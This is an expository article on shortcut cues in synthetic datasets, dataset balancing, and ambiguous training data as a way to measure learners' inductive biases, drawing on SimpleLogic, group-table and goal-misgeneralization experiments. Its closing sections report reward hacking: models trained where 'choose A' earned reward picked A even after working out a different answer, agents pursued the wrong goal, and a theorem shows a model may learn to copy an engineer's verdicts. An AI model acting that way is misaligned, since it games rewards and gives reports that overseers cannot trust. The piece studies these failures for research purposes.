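Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, asked whether BERT, a language model then in wide use, could learn to reason from examples. Their puzzles, called SimpleLogic, leave out most of what makes language difficult. Each puzzle has some facts, some implications (if-then statements) and a query. The label is "true" if the query follows and "false" if it doesn't. A small puzzle of this kind might read:

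- **Facts:** Alice is calm. Alice is tired.
- **Implications:** If calm, then kind. If kind and tired, then quiet. If rude, then loud.

The query "Alice is quiet" is true. Calm implies kind, and kind and tired together imply quiet, so the proof takes two steps, a reasoning depth of 2. "Alice is loud" is false because nothing makes Alice rude. The real puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 implications, and reach a depth of 6. The adjectives mean nothing beyond what the implications state, so a learner needs no knowledge of the world.

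Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle up to depth 10. The first of its 12 layers sorts the text into facts, implications and query. Each later layer carries out one step of reasoning by checking which implications have all their conditions proved and marking their conclusions as proved too. BERT can therefore represent the intended rule, but they still had to find out whether training would lead to it.

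### Two generators for the same puzzles

Choosing uniformly among all possible SimpleLogic puzzles would make a poor dataset, because over 99.99% of them have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 implications. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote two generators. Rule-Priority (RP) picks the number of adjectives, facts and implications, fills them in at random and then works out the label. Label-Priority (LP) first decides which adjectives are true, then draws facts and implications consistent with those choices. Both can produce every puzzle, but with different probabilities.

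They trained one BERT model on each generator, using 80,000 puzzles for each depth (including those set aside for testing). The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
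| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The laws of logic are the same in both datasets, so a network that had learned them would do well on both. Training a network on a mixture of RP and LP didn't solve the problem. It did well on new puzzles from the mixture but scored only 55.2% at depth 6 on a variant of LP with more alternative proofs.

### Why more implications make "true" likelier

Adding implications to a puzzle can change its label from "false" to "true" but never from "true" to "false", because an extra implication can complete a proof but can't undo one. So if a generator draws implications at random for a given set of adjectives and facts, without regard to the label, the share of "true" puzzles can't fall as the number of implications rises. In RP, 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 implications were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80.

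By the same reasoning, the number of facts is a cue, and so is the length of the implications, since an implication with three conditions is harder to satisfy than one with a single condition. Zhang and colleagues found all three cues in RP, in LP and under uniform sampling. The exact relation between cue and label differs between generators, so a network that relies on it in one dataset makes mistakes in another.

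To find out whether BERT used the number of implications, they discarded puzzles from RP until, for each number of implications, half the remaining puzzles were true. They balanced only the puzzles with up to 80 implications, which make up 90% of the total. Balancing would have kept 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 implications but nearly all of the 6,860 with 38. To preserve the original distribution of implication counts, they generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor.

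At depth 6, the BERT trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the cue. But the BERT trained on balanced puzzles also scored slightly lower on balanced puzzles (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%), so the balanced puzzles may be a little harder. Stronger evidence comes from LP, where balancing this one cue in the training data raised accuracy from 57.3% to 68.1%.

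### The argument that removal is infeasible

Balancing several cues together by discarding puzzles requires generating far more puzzles. If 97.5% of the puzzles with some combination of properties are true, only one in 40 is false. Half the puzzles in a balanced set must be false, so the designer has to generate 20 times as many puzzles as the set will contain. In general, if a share *p* of the puzzles has the more common label, the designer has to generate 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many.

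| Puzzles from RP with | Share that are true | Times as many puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| also an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| also 58 implications | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Length here is the average number of adjectives per statement, with each fact counted as one. The factors are lower bounds because they cover a single combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided.

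Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is computationally infeasible, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult. Their argument combines four claims:

1. Logic puzzles contain cues whichever generator produces them.
2. There are too many cues to list, because combinations of cues are also cues.
3. A network trained on data with cues will use them instead of the intended rule.
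4. The cost of removing cues grows roughly exponentially with their number.

The claim about generators holds only if they ignore the label when they sample implications. Zhang and colleagues make an exception for adversarially constructed datasets, and a designer can build one. In the puzzle about Alice, replacing "If calm, then kind" with "If rude, then kind" makes "Alice is quiet" false. Both versions have two facts, three implications and the same number of conditions, so none of the three cues distinguishes them.

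Nobody can list every cue that predicts the label, but a designer only has to worry about cues that a learner can find and use more easily than the intended rule. The rule itself, "the query follows from the facts", also predicts the label, and the designer wants to keep it. The claim about networks fits what BERT did, but later experiments show that other kinds of training can change the outcome.

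The claim about the resources needed to remove shortcuts is the weakest, because the figures apply only to discarding puzzles from RP. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) build balanced data directly, using a program that makes a near-copy of each puzzle with the opposite label. To turn a false puzzle true, the program adds one implication that completes a proof and removes another with the same conclusion. To turn a true RP puzzle false, it removes facts or implications until the proof fails, and usually adds a replacement for each that doesn't restore the proof.

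The table shows how strongly four properties correlate with the label before and after this step. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Property | RP before | RP after | LP before | LP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of implications | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
| Implications per fact | −0.139 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
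| Implications that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |

The program took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores to make new near-copies of 700,000 puzzles for each of 15 passes through the data. That is less than a third of the processor time Zhang and colleagues spent balancing one cue, although the hardware was different.

The method leaves some cues behind. In RP, the number of implications that conclude the query still has a correlation of 0.131 with the label. Among the altered RP puzzles alone, that correlation is −0.247, almost the reverse of the correlation in the original puzzles, which the averages don't show. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network able to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could use the cue in one direction for the originals and in the other for the altered ones.

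### What balancing does to the learner

Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer Transformers on RP and tested them on LP, with puzzles up to depth 6. Adding the near-copies raised average accuracy from 77% to 85%, with the total number of training puzzles held constant. The averages cover only three runs, and the scores without near-copies varied considerably.

Those networks gave their answers directly, but they had also been trained to write out derivations. When Vompa and Tammet trained a basic network on answers alone, the near-copies cut its accuracy on RP, the generator it had trained on, from 87.9% to 55.7%. They suggest that a network that depends on cues has nothing left to learn from once the cues are gone. A score that collapses after a dataset is cleaned therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the cleaning broke the dataset.

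With near-copies, derivations and more layers, the failure that Zhang and colleagues described largely disappears. A 24-layer network trained only on RP answered 99.3% of the LP puzzles correctly without writing any steps, so Transformers can learn from one generator and succeed on the other. Extra layers didn't help when the training left out derivations. The networks received labels marking each word as a fact, condition or conclusion, and Vompa and Tammet measure the depth of false puzzles differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable with BERT's.

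### A task whose cues can't all be balanced

In SimpleLogic, a designer can hold the number of implications fixed and still produce both labels. Some tasks don't allow this for every cue. Suppose each scene contains circles and squares, and the label is "yes" if there are more circles than squares. The generator draws each count uniformly from 0 to 3, so there are 16 equally likely scenes.

| | 0 squares | 1 square | 2 squares | 3 squares | Best guess from circles alone |
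|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 circles | no | no | no | no | "no", right 4 times in 4 |
| 1 circle | yes | no | no | no | "no", right 3 times in 4 |
| 2 circles | yes | yes | no | no | either, right 2 times in 4 |
| 3 circles | yes | yes | yes | no | "yes", right 3 times in 4 |

A learner that counts only the circles gets 12 of the 16 right, or 75%. Counting only the squares also gives 75%.

The designer might try to make the number of circles useless for predicting the answer. Scenes without circles must be removed, since they are never a "yes". Suppose the designer keeps only the scenes with one or two circles and adjusts their frequencies so that, for each number of circles, half the scenes are "yes". A learner that counts only the circles now scores 50%. But the only "yes" scene with one circle has no squares, so it has to appear three times as often as each "no" scene with one circle.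 Scenes with no squares are now always "yes", and scenes with two or three squares are always "no". A learner that counts only the squares scores 92%, up from 75%. Keeping and balancing the scenes with three circles as well lowers this only to 89%.

A better choice of frequencies can't solve the problem, because no generator can balance both counts. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that every number of circles in the data appears equally often with "yes" and "no", and so does every number of squares.
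2. Take the smallest number of circles that appears. Some scene with that many circles is a "yes", so it has fewer squares than circles. The smallest number of squares must therefore be below the smallest number of circles.
3. Now take the smallest number of squares. Some scene with that many squares is a "no", so it has no more circles than squares. The smallest number of circles must therefore be no larger than the smallest number of squares.
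4. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no such data exists.

The proof requires only that both labels occur at each count, not that they occur equally often. Every generator for this task therefore produces at least one count that determines the label.

The designer can still make such giveaways rare. If the counts run from 0 to 10 and the designer keeps only scenes in which they differ by one, such as six circles and five squares, 20 scenes remain. For each number of circles from 1 to 9, the answer is "yes" in one scene and "no" in another, so the number of circles reveals the answer only when it is 0 or 10. The best guess based on circles alone is then right in 11 of the 20 scenes, or 55%, and the same is true for squares. With counts up to 100, the figure is 50.5%.

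The repair creates rule ambiguity. Every "yes" scene has exactly one more circle than squares, so "exactly one more" fits the data as well as "more" does. "At least as many" fits too, because there are no ties. The rules give different answers for a scene with five circles and two squares, or one with three of each, but the generator never produces such scenes.

One compromise is to draw one scene in ten from the other 101 combinations, including ties. A large training set then contains scenes that contradict each rival rule, and a rule that uses only one count still scores only 57%. But "exactly one more" scores about 96% and "at least as many" about 99%, so a learner can do very well without the intended rule. Drawing more scenes from the other combinations lowers the score for "exactly one more" but raises the score for rules that use only one count. The designer has to decide which shortcut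 matters more for the skill under test.

### Whether any single property should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict standard for datasets that test language understanding. In *Competency Problems*, they define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, each has a 50% probability given any one feature. The word "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a reader who understands the language knows that "not amazing" isn't praise. Gardner and colleagues argue that if a dataset is meant to test understanding, the word alone shouldn't help predict the label.

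Even a small bias in data collection can make a word predict the label. Suppose a word appears equally often in positive and negative examples, but the data collector rejects a share *r* of the negative ones. The positive share of the remaining examples with that word is then 1/(2 − *r*), so rejecting one in ten gives 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the figure back to 50%, but it does make the bias easier to detect. With a common statistical threshold, a word that appears in 100 examples is flagged only if about 60% of them are positive, while for a word that appears in 10,000, about 51% is enough.

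Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave a trained network single words on their own. The network gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this may not reflect how the network treats words in a sentence.

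Their analysis also applies to edited data. Under strong independence assumptions, small edits to biased examples produce an unbiased set if they reverse the label about half the time. In a matched pair, the edit always reverses the label, so among the altered examples alone, the original cue can predict the opposite label, as it does in the altered logic puzzles. The designer has to keep both the original and altered examples for the cue to cancel.

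The counting task can't meet the competency standard, because the number of circles is part of the rule. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes a similar objection using restaurant reviews. In a dataset where reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change a reviewer's opinion, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does. Eisenstein calculates that even in a tiny artificial grammar, every word is uninformative only if the dish is unrelated to the opinion and exactly half of both the positive and the negative reviews contain a negation. Larger grammars need more such coincidences. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most misleading features in language tasks resemble "delicious", in that the label depends on them.

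For a toy dataset, this distinction is more useful than the strict standard. The intended rule doesn't depend on the background or the line width, so the designer can make those uninformative without affecting the task. The number of circles has to stay informative to some degree, so the designer tries to keep a learner from performing well using the count alone.

Balancing each property separately also leaves combinations of properties that a learner can use as shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a learner can memorise the four pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will get "not very good" wrong.

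The designer could also balance pairs of properties, then triples, but this eventually destroys the task. In the eight-object world, suppose red circles and blue squares get "yes" and the other objects get "no". Half of the circles get "yes", as do half of the red objects and half of the small ones, so each property is balanced on its own, but shape and colour together still determine the label. To balance that combination, the designer would have to label some red circles "yes" and others "no". If that choice depended on size, the three properties together would determine the label. Balancing all three would give identical objects different labels, and the items would no longer be well-posed.

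Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on likely assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A balanced dataset would stop a model from learning these assumptions. This is a strong objection for ordinary language but a weak one for a toy dataset of well-posed items, where the input contains everything the answer depends on.

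### When one cue replaces another

In the counting task, making the circles useless raised the accuracy of the squares. Networks can also switch from one cue to another during training, even when the data stays the same. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two independent cues in each of several tasks. One was a particular word or number, and the other was a match between the two halves of the input. They then trained BERT with methods that suppress a known cue, specifying only the first.

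The table shows results for one method, which gives less weight to training examples whose label the known cue predicts. The first two result columns show how far BERT's answers followed each cue, where 50% means not at all. The last column shows its accuracy on items with neither cue. Each arrow goes from the result of ordinary training to the result with the method.

| Task | Followed known cue | Followed hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
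|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 99% → 50% | 53% → 59% | 95% → 94% |
| Compare the sums of the first five numbers | 98% → 50% | 61% → 90% | 83% → 80% |
| Check whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 98% → 50% | 69% → 100% | 50% → 50% |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" statements | 85% → 49% | 64% → 90% | 100% → 100% |

The method removed BERT's dependence on the known cue in every task but didn't improve its accuracy without cues in any of them. BERT never learned the divisibility task, and its answers there came to follow the hidden cue almost perfectly. Difficulty doesn't explain every shift to the hidden cue, because BERT could evaluate "and" and "or" statements almost perfectly and still followed the hidden cue in 90% of cases when that cue was present.

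The size of the shift depends on the method. When BERT compared sums, two other methods left its agreement with the hidden cue at 63% and 56%, close to the original 61%. But a designer who measured only the known cue would have judged all three methods successful.

### Whether newer models still learn such statistics

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small Transformers from scratch on chains of implications. Networks trained only on final answers tended to memorise examples or exploit biases in the data. Those that learned to write out the intermediate steps acquired identifiable mechanisms for applying an implication and linking it to the next.

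Vompa and Tammet found a similar contrast in unbalanced data. They trained the same type of network on ordinary RP puzzles, without near-copies, and tested it on LP. It scored 56.8% when trained to answer at once and 93.0% when trained to write a derivation first. Writing a derivation gives the network more computation, which probably explains some of the difference. The derivation also provides extra labels, and the number of implications can't predict which adjective the next step should prove. Adding steps to the training data may therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut more than balancing the data does.

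Large general-purpose models, by contrast, can attempt the puzzles without training on either generator. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) tested several on SimpleLogic-style puzzles up to depth 11, written with either English adjectives or random strings of characters. GPT-5 solved every puzzle in both versions. Counting facts or implications could not produce that score, because such counts almost never determine the label with certainty.

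Claude Opus 4.1 solved 93% of the English puzzles but 65% of those with random strings, although the logic was the same. Roy and colleagues recorded unparseable replies as 0, which may account for some of the gap. Smaller models they trained on puzzles up to depth 7 scored 71% to 76% on the English version and 53% to 61% on the random-string version, and their accuracy fell towards chance as depth increased.

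Written steps also matter for large models. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion adjustable values. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on LP at depth 2 and beyond. With written steps, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both generators.

Cues can still distort comparisons between models that reason well and models that don't. *JustLogic* (2025) presents a generated benchmark where the task is to label a statement true, false or uncertain based on a paragraph. A simple program answers "uncertain" if the paragraph never mentions the statement's subject matter, and otherwise chooses between true and false by looking for negations. It scores 71.8% without any deduction. Part of this cue comes from the task, since a paragraph can't settle a claim about something it doesn't mention. The designer can weaken it by writing more uncertain statements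 about things the paragraph mentions. The cue helped weak models far more than strong ones. Removing it increased GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B, an older open model, from 24.2 to 34.1 percentage points.

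## Datasets that are ambiguous on purpose

Rule ambiguity spoils a dataset meant to teach one rule, but it is useful for studying the learner. If two rules fit the training examples, the learner's answers on inputs where the rules disagree can show which one it adopted. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, so the choice is evidence of the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to adopt some rules over others that fit the same examples. However, the learner may adopt a third rule that the designer never thought of.

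### Two rules for four numbers

Suppose each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the two possible rules are addition modulo 4 and bitwise exclusive-or (XOR), which compares the numbers in binary and gives a 1 in each position where they differ. For 1 and 2 (01 and 10 in binary), both rules give 3. For 1 and 3 (01 and 11), addition gives 0 and XOR gives 2.

The rules agree on 12 of the 16 pairs. They differ only when both numbers are odd, because that is when addition carries a 1 from the last binary digit to the one before it. Where they differ, the table lists the answer from addition first.

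| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

The designer trains a learner on the 12 shared pairs and tests it on the other four. Each test pair could have any of four answers, so 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 rules fit the training pairs. If addition and XOR were the only two, one test pair would be enough to show which one the learner had learned. One of the other rules gives 0 whenever both numbers are odd. It matches addition on two test pairs and XOR on the other two, so it scores 50% against each. A designer who expects only addition or XOR might mistake this rule for a mix of the two.

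In both planned tables, no number appears twice in the same row or column. Addition and XOR are the only two of the 256 rules with this property. A learner limited to such rules would have to learn one of these two, but neural networks don't necessarily have that limit.

### Networks that learned neither table

Both four-number tables describe groups. A group is a set with an operation for combining its elements, where the placement of brackets doesn't affect the result, one element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element can be undone by an element of the set. Researchers ran the same kind of experiment with two groups of 120 elements.

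In both groups, each element consists of one of 60 rearrangements of five objects and an on/off switch. In the first table, if the first element's switch is on, it alters the second element's rearrangement before the two rearrangements combine. In the second table, the rearrangements combine unaltered. The tables agree on the half of the entries where the first element's switch is off, and on a tenth of the remaining entries, where the alteration changes nothing, for a total of 7,920 of 14,400 entries, or 55%.

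The researchers trained 100 small networks on all the shared entries, varying only the networks' starting values. About 90 memorised the shared entries without learning either table. About four learned the first table and six the other, which is too few to show a preference. The researchers then trained 10,000 networks on a pair of smaller groups with 24 elements each. Of these networks, 93% learned neither table, 6.5% learned the table for the group of all rearrangements of four objects, and 0.5% learned the other. This is a clear preference, but only among the 7% of networks that learned either table.

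When the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the entries shared by the 120-element tables, the networks always got the rest of the shared entries right. So the other networks had not simply failed to generalise, and a test set of shared entries would not have identified them.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a related limit on telling apart two processes from noisy data when they differ only slightly within the observed range. If the noise has variance σ² and the difference is about ε, no method can reliably choose between the processes with far fewer than σ²/ε² examples. The limit applies to cross-validation too, which repeatedly holds back part of the data as a test.

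On the entries where the two tables differ, the networks that learned neither table gave a wide variety of answers, and most were not just mixtures of the two tables. Many networks kept changing these answers late in training, after their answers to the training pairs had stopped changing. Others had settled, possibly on simple rules that nobody has identified. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes similar instability in language models whose training sentences fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure. Some runs settled on one rule and others kept switching between the two, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed steady.

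### Whether the simpler rule wins

Predicting that a network will adopt the simpler of two rules requires a way to tell which rule is simpler. For one pair of groups, the networks learned only the table in which the order of the elements doesn't matter, which seems the simpler one. Another pair, addition modulo 100 and addition modulo 50 combined with a switch, was a larger version of the four-number tables. The networks learned neither, perhaps because some answers were more common than others among the shared entries. The researchers found no measure of a table's complexity that consistently predicted which table a network would learn.

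Measurements of the trained networks did somewhat better. Networks that learned the favoured 24-element table tended to have lower training error, smaller weights and a lower score on an estimate of how complex their solution was. But these measures rose and fell together, so the experiment could not show which mattered. Many networks that learned neither table also had low values. Because the measurements were taken after training, they are also more useful for explaining which table a network learned than for predicting it.

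Huh, Horesh and Jeong (2025), in *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor*, propose a measure that applies to the table itself. Their model represents each element as a matrix, and the table's score is the lowest sensitivity the model's outputs can have to small changes in the matrices while still reproducing the whole table. For a table of *n* elements, the lowest possible score is 3*n*². A table with no repeated element in any row or column reaches this minimum only if it is the table of a group, apart from relabeling.

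For the four-number tables, addition and XOR both reach the minimum of 48, but none of the other 254 rules can. Each of those rules repeats a number in some row or column, and Huh and colleagues prove that such a table reaches the minimum only if the rows or columns involved are identical. In the 12 training pairs, all the rows and columns already differ. The measure therefore excludes every unplanned rule but doesn't distinguish between the two planned ones. The 120-element tables tie in the same way, at 43,200. The result applies to the best solutions of one kind of model, but most networks in the group experiments learned no group.

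Complexity has better predicted how networks classify simple pictures. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WCST-ML, named after a card-sorting test from psychology. Each training picture shows one object whose colour, scale, shape and orientation each predict its label perfectly. Each cue has three values, which makes 81 possible combinations. The training pictures contain only three of these, while the test pictures contain all 81. A network that follows only one cue scores 100% when the test labels are based on that cue and 33.3% when they are based on any other.

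Scimeca and colleagues trained three very different types of network, ten times each. All of them followed colour almost perfectly, although one type also used the other cues to some extent. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks mostly followed scale. In another experiment, they trained networks to use shape, scale or orientation, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. With large enough disturbances, the networks switched to colour.

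To estimate each cue's complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of one network that could learn it with under 1% error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order closely matches the order in which the networks preferred the cues. Another family of networks could rank the cues differently.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label. The networks followed ethnicity most and age least, but none of the three cues alone could account for their perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training. The researchers suspect an additional cue that nobody had labeled, but the networks may instead have combined the known cues. For example, a network that took a majority vote among three two-valued cues would get every such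 picture right but agree with each cue on only 75% of all combinations of cue values.

When one rule fits the labels less well than the other, the size of the dataset also affects which one a model prefers. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) models learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule and corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time, and a rule that is always right takes 100 more bits to describe. Correcting the cue's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the cue gives the shorter description up to about 213 examples, and the accurate rule gives the shorter one beyond that. If both rules fit perfectly, neither needs corrections, so on this account more data would not change the preference.

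### A third rule hidden in the colours

In an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, an agent (a program that chooses actions and receives rewards) learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agent usually went to the gem. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines, but training could not reveal this because both rules led to the yellow line.

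Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the test pictures for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and their first agent still preferred the gem. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line.

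Their proposed explanation is that the agents receive a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, with no single channel for yellow. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find the yellow line using either one.

| What the agent looks for | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Anything yellow | Gem | Gem |
| Any line | Line | Line |
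| The line as it appears in the red channel | Line | Gem |
| The line as it appears in the green channel | Gem | Line |

The original test, with a red line, can't separate "yellow" from the rule about the green channel. A test with only a green line would make the green-channel rule look like a preference for shape. Using both tests distinguishes all four rules, because each rule gives a different pair of choices.

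Color channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so an experiment with ten runs would probably have missed this behavior.

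Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how long agents took to reach an object, because an agent that wanders at random also ends up at one. Trained agents took about four steps, and random agents took 96. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses another check, scoring agents on both the intended and the unintended goal. Agents that failed at the intended goal did well on the unintended one, so they could still act competently.

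### Learning both rules

The image benchmark HappyFaces requires an algorithm to learn two rules that fit the same labeled data. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled pictures, the word always matches the expression, so a classifier could use either. The algorithm also receives unlabeled pictures, some with a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". It has to produce one classifier for words and one for expressions. A person can then label one mismatched picture to show which classifier was intended.

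One simple approach, which a reader of the announcement described, is to sort the unlabeled pictures into four groups and use the labeled pictures to identify the two groups in which word and expression match. There are two ways to assign the labels to the other two groups, and each gives a classifier. This works only if the pictures fall into groups by word and expression. They could also divide by some other property, and then two classifiers might not be enough.

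The task gets harder as pictures with mismatched cues become rarer. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which trains several functions that all fit the labeled data, tends to work best when about half of the unlabeled pictures are mismatched. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested this method and a similar one on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Both methods got worse at using the vehicle as the share of unlabeled pictures with matching cues rose from half to all.

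### People and early language models

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used a set of six tasks called AmbiBench to compare people with the language models of the time. In each task, the sentences have two properties, such as whether the subject is human and whether the location is indoors, and only one of them determines whether the label is X or Y. There are three such pairs of properties, and each property determines the label in one task.

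With one example of each label and no hint about the property, people scored about 50% on most tasks, as expected from guessing. They scored 100% when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. They did not find this bias in the models.

They then showed people and models up to 20 examples, one at a time. If the two properties vary independently and evenly, each example after the first has a 50% chance of distinguishing the two rules, so the chance that both still fit after six examples is 1 in 32. One version of GPT-3 trained by OpenAI with human feedback identified the rule better than the people did, but an ideal learner that knew the two possible rules did much better than any model. That standard applies only when there are two possible rules, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a real task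 could have infinitely many.

Training a plain version of GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous examples from four tasks improved it enough to match or beat the feedback-trained version on the other two tasks. Training on examples in which only one property varied gave no improvement, so the gain came from practice at resolving ambiguity and not just from familiarity with the format.

In a follow-up study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models, now long out of date, 16 examples that fitted two rules. One set contained favourable film reviews and unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on opinion or topic. The models strongly favoured opinion. This problem also matters for designers who add examples to exclude a rule.

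Si and colleagues then tried to steer a feedback-trained model towards the less usual rule in each pair. At first, the model followed that rule in 30.5% of test cases on average. Including examples that contradicted the other rule raised this only to 51.6%, while adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. The model had learned its preferences from earlier training, and examples that made the data unambiguous were often too weak to override them. Because there were only two labels, every answer matched one of the two planned rules, so the scores could not show whether the model was following a third rule.

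### Why alignment researchers use ambiguous training

Developers can reward good behaviour only in situations they can produce and check. A model will do well in those situations if it has learned either the intended goal or a different goal that has the same consequences there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the second case, called *goal misgeneralisation*, with an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

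*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. For example, a model might learn to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. If every verdict in training is right, the goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" fit equally well, but they lead to different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that copies the engineer.

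The theorem proves only that this can happen, not how often it does. Its condition leaves out inductive bias, which deliberately ambiguous datasets are meant to measure. The result is stronger if the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict. The training data then fits only the wrong goal, so every fully capable agent will copy the engineer.

The researchers who trained networks on group tables had a similar motive. Some alignment researchers argue that a model is unlikely to end up with the intended goal, because so many harmful goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. The group researchers wanted to replace such arguments with measurements of how a rule's complexity relates to how often networks learn it, and they only partly succeeded.

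### Letters, flags and language tags

Recent experiments are closer to how developers train language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A, so "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward. They trained models on these questions, tested them on questions with the correct answer in random positions, and compared them with models trained on shuffled answers.

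| Model | Accuracy, shuffled training | Accuracy, always-A training | Chose A, shuffled training | Chose A, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Some models worked out the correct answer in writing and then chose A anyway, which neither planned rule describes. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this behavior in 66% of the test items, while a stricter check of the final number found it in 19%. Some models recovered after 200 more training steps on shuffled answers, but in two of three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects.

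In another set of experiments, the researchers gave a large Qwen model prompts with a tag such as "[lang: English]" and trained it on answers in that language. "Follow the tag" and "always answer in English" both fit this data. Before training, the model already followed the tag at least 95% of the time. The researchers counted a change of behaviour only if the model kept more than 90% of its score on a general knowledge test.

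| Tags in training | Tag in the test | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Answered in English |
| Spanish | English | Followed the tag |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Followed the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Answered in some form of English |

Varying the tag usually kept the model responding to it, but only if the tag's values required really different answers. Swapping Spanish and English reversed the result. This may be because Qwen had seen much more English, though the researchers find that explanation unsatisfying.

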